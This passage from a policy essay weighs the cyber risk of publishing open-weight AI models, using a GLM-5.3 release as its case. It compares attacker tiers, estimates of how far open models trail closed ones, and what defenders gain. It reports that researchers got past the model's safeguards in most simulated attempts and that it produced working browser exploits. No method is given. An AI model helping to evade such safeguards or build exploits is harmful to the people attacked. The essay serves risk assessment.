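Later tests confirmed that the model was capable. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Ament, Edelman and colleagues found that it could produce working Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each, which is the OC1 budget (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

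The Chrome exploit in RAND's example cost $500,000, but that price isn't comparable to the cost of the Firefox exploits. The Firefox exploits relied on flaws whose fixes hadn't yet reached users, so they would soon stop working. An amateur would also need to know how to run such a project, but the cost alone would not prevent an OC1 attacker from trying.

The safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.AI, but AISI also had little difficulty getting past the safeguards of the open models it had tested earlier.

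Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't assign it to a zone. Under their rules, full publication implies that the model is in the green zone, where even copies with their safeguards removed pose a broadly acceptable risk. Given the evidence from Irregular and from Ament and colleagues, that placement is hard to accept without a published argument about who could use the model and how much harm they could do.

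Two weeks also gave defenders little time. If a partner had found a serious flaw on the first day and the software's maker had taken a week to write a fix, users would have had seven days to install it. RAND's SL1 benchmark allows a company two weeks to update most devices. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for security exploits. A developer can't enforce registration once it has released the weights.

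### How far open models trail closed ones

Developers can justify publishing a model by showing that equally capable ones are already available, so it matters how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released through most of 2025. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) matched that open model to closed ones from the previous December and February. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated gaps for two newer models in December.

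| Source | Open model | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
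| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

The estimates use different tests, so the differences between them don't establish a trend. But AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. The longer gap Barry found in October may reflect that jump.

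The same gap affects different attackers very differently. In a hypothetical case, a closed model with effective safeguards appears in January. Developer A could publish an equally capable open model in July, and its rival, developer B, will publish one in October whatever A does.

| Attacker | Gets the capability if A publishes | Gets it if A withholds | Effect of A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
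| OC1, which can't steal a model or get past the safeguards | July | October | Three months earlier |
| OC5, which has a comparable model of its own | January | January | None |

The amateur waits six months for an open model, while the state doesn't wait. A's decision accounts for only three of the months before October. If the closed model's safeguards were easy to evade, the amateur would also have had the capability in January, and A's decision would mainly give them privacy.

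AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can get ready for the same capabilities to spread without safeguards. This gives defenders a real advantage against amateurs but helps little against a state that has had a similar model all along. Z.AI's two-week delay added about 7 percent to a gap of six and a half months.

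A developer therefore needs a separate baseline for each tier. For OC1, the best open model is usually the right comparison, and for OC5 it is the best model that the state can build or steal. Tse and colleagues instead suggest basing the amount of testing on how a release compares with the closed frontier, with lighter checks for models well below it. A model could then get a light review even if it is much better than anything an amateur can download. They also advise measuring marginal risk against existing tools, which would catch this problem only if the developer asks which of those tools each attacker can use.

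### What defenders gain

RAND's levels describe only attackers. A developer that works through them will record how much a release helps a ransomware gang but not how much it helps a hospital's technicians, even if it helps both equally.

Defenders can ask much the same questions as attackers, namely whether they can use the model and whether they had an adequate substitute. Some had an excellent substitute in Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gave to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Developers can therefore help defenders a great deal without publishing weights, but only the defenders they choose. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that attackers gained open models close to the frontier just as defenders were shut out of the best closed one.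 Saxe also expects a black market in hosted open models and attack tools, so the complaint supports giving defenders closed models at least as much as it supports publishing weights.

Small defenders have the most to gain from open-weight models. A town council with one technician and $1,000 to spend has resources similar to an OC1 attacker's, and an AI company is unlikely to offer it early access to a model. An open model also lets an organisation investigate a break-in without sending confidential data to a developer. AISI lists this privacy among the benefits of open weights, as well as the assurance that a provider can't change or withdraw the model. AISI's own research on model transparency relies partly on access to weights.

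Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. According to The Next Web, SaferAI's Papadatos calls this claim overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can.

Each argument is stronger for a different kind of flaw. If 10,000 organisations use the same program, one defender who finds a flaw can help protect all of them. But if only 70 percent install the fix within a month, 3,000 remain exposed, many of them small organisations with nobody to do the work. A flaw in one hospital's own network is worse still, because no outsider can repair it. Open models make flaws easier to find, but the benefit is limited when there are too few people to fix them.

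*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in autumn 2026 that people called "Black October". Incident responders were under strain, but Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. The number of known vulnerabilities was still rising steeply, and Lambert expected it to take a long time to level off.

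Defenders gain less from open weights in biology than in cybersecurity. They can't patch a weakness in the human body as they would a software flaw, and vaccines and DNA screening require institutions and money that open weights don't provide. A developer could reasonably publish a model that was somewhat useful to hackers but withhold one that was equally useful to people planning a biological attack.

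In cybersecurity, widespread defensive use of an open model might even leave the strongest attackers worse off. If thousands of defenders search common software with a capable model, they may find some of the secret flaws that states rely on. Publication could then increase what an OC1 attacker can do while reducing what an OC5 operation can do. A developer that considered only how much the model helps each tier would miss this effect.
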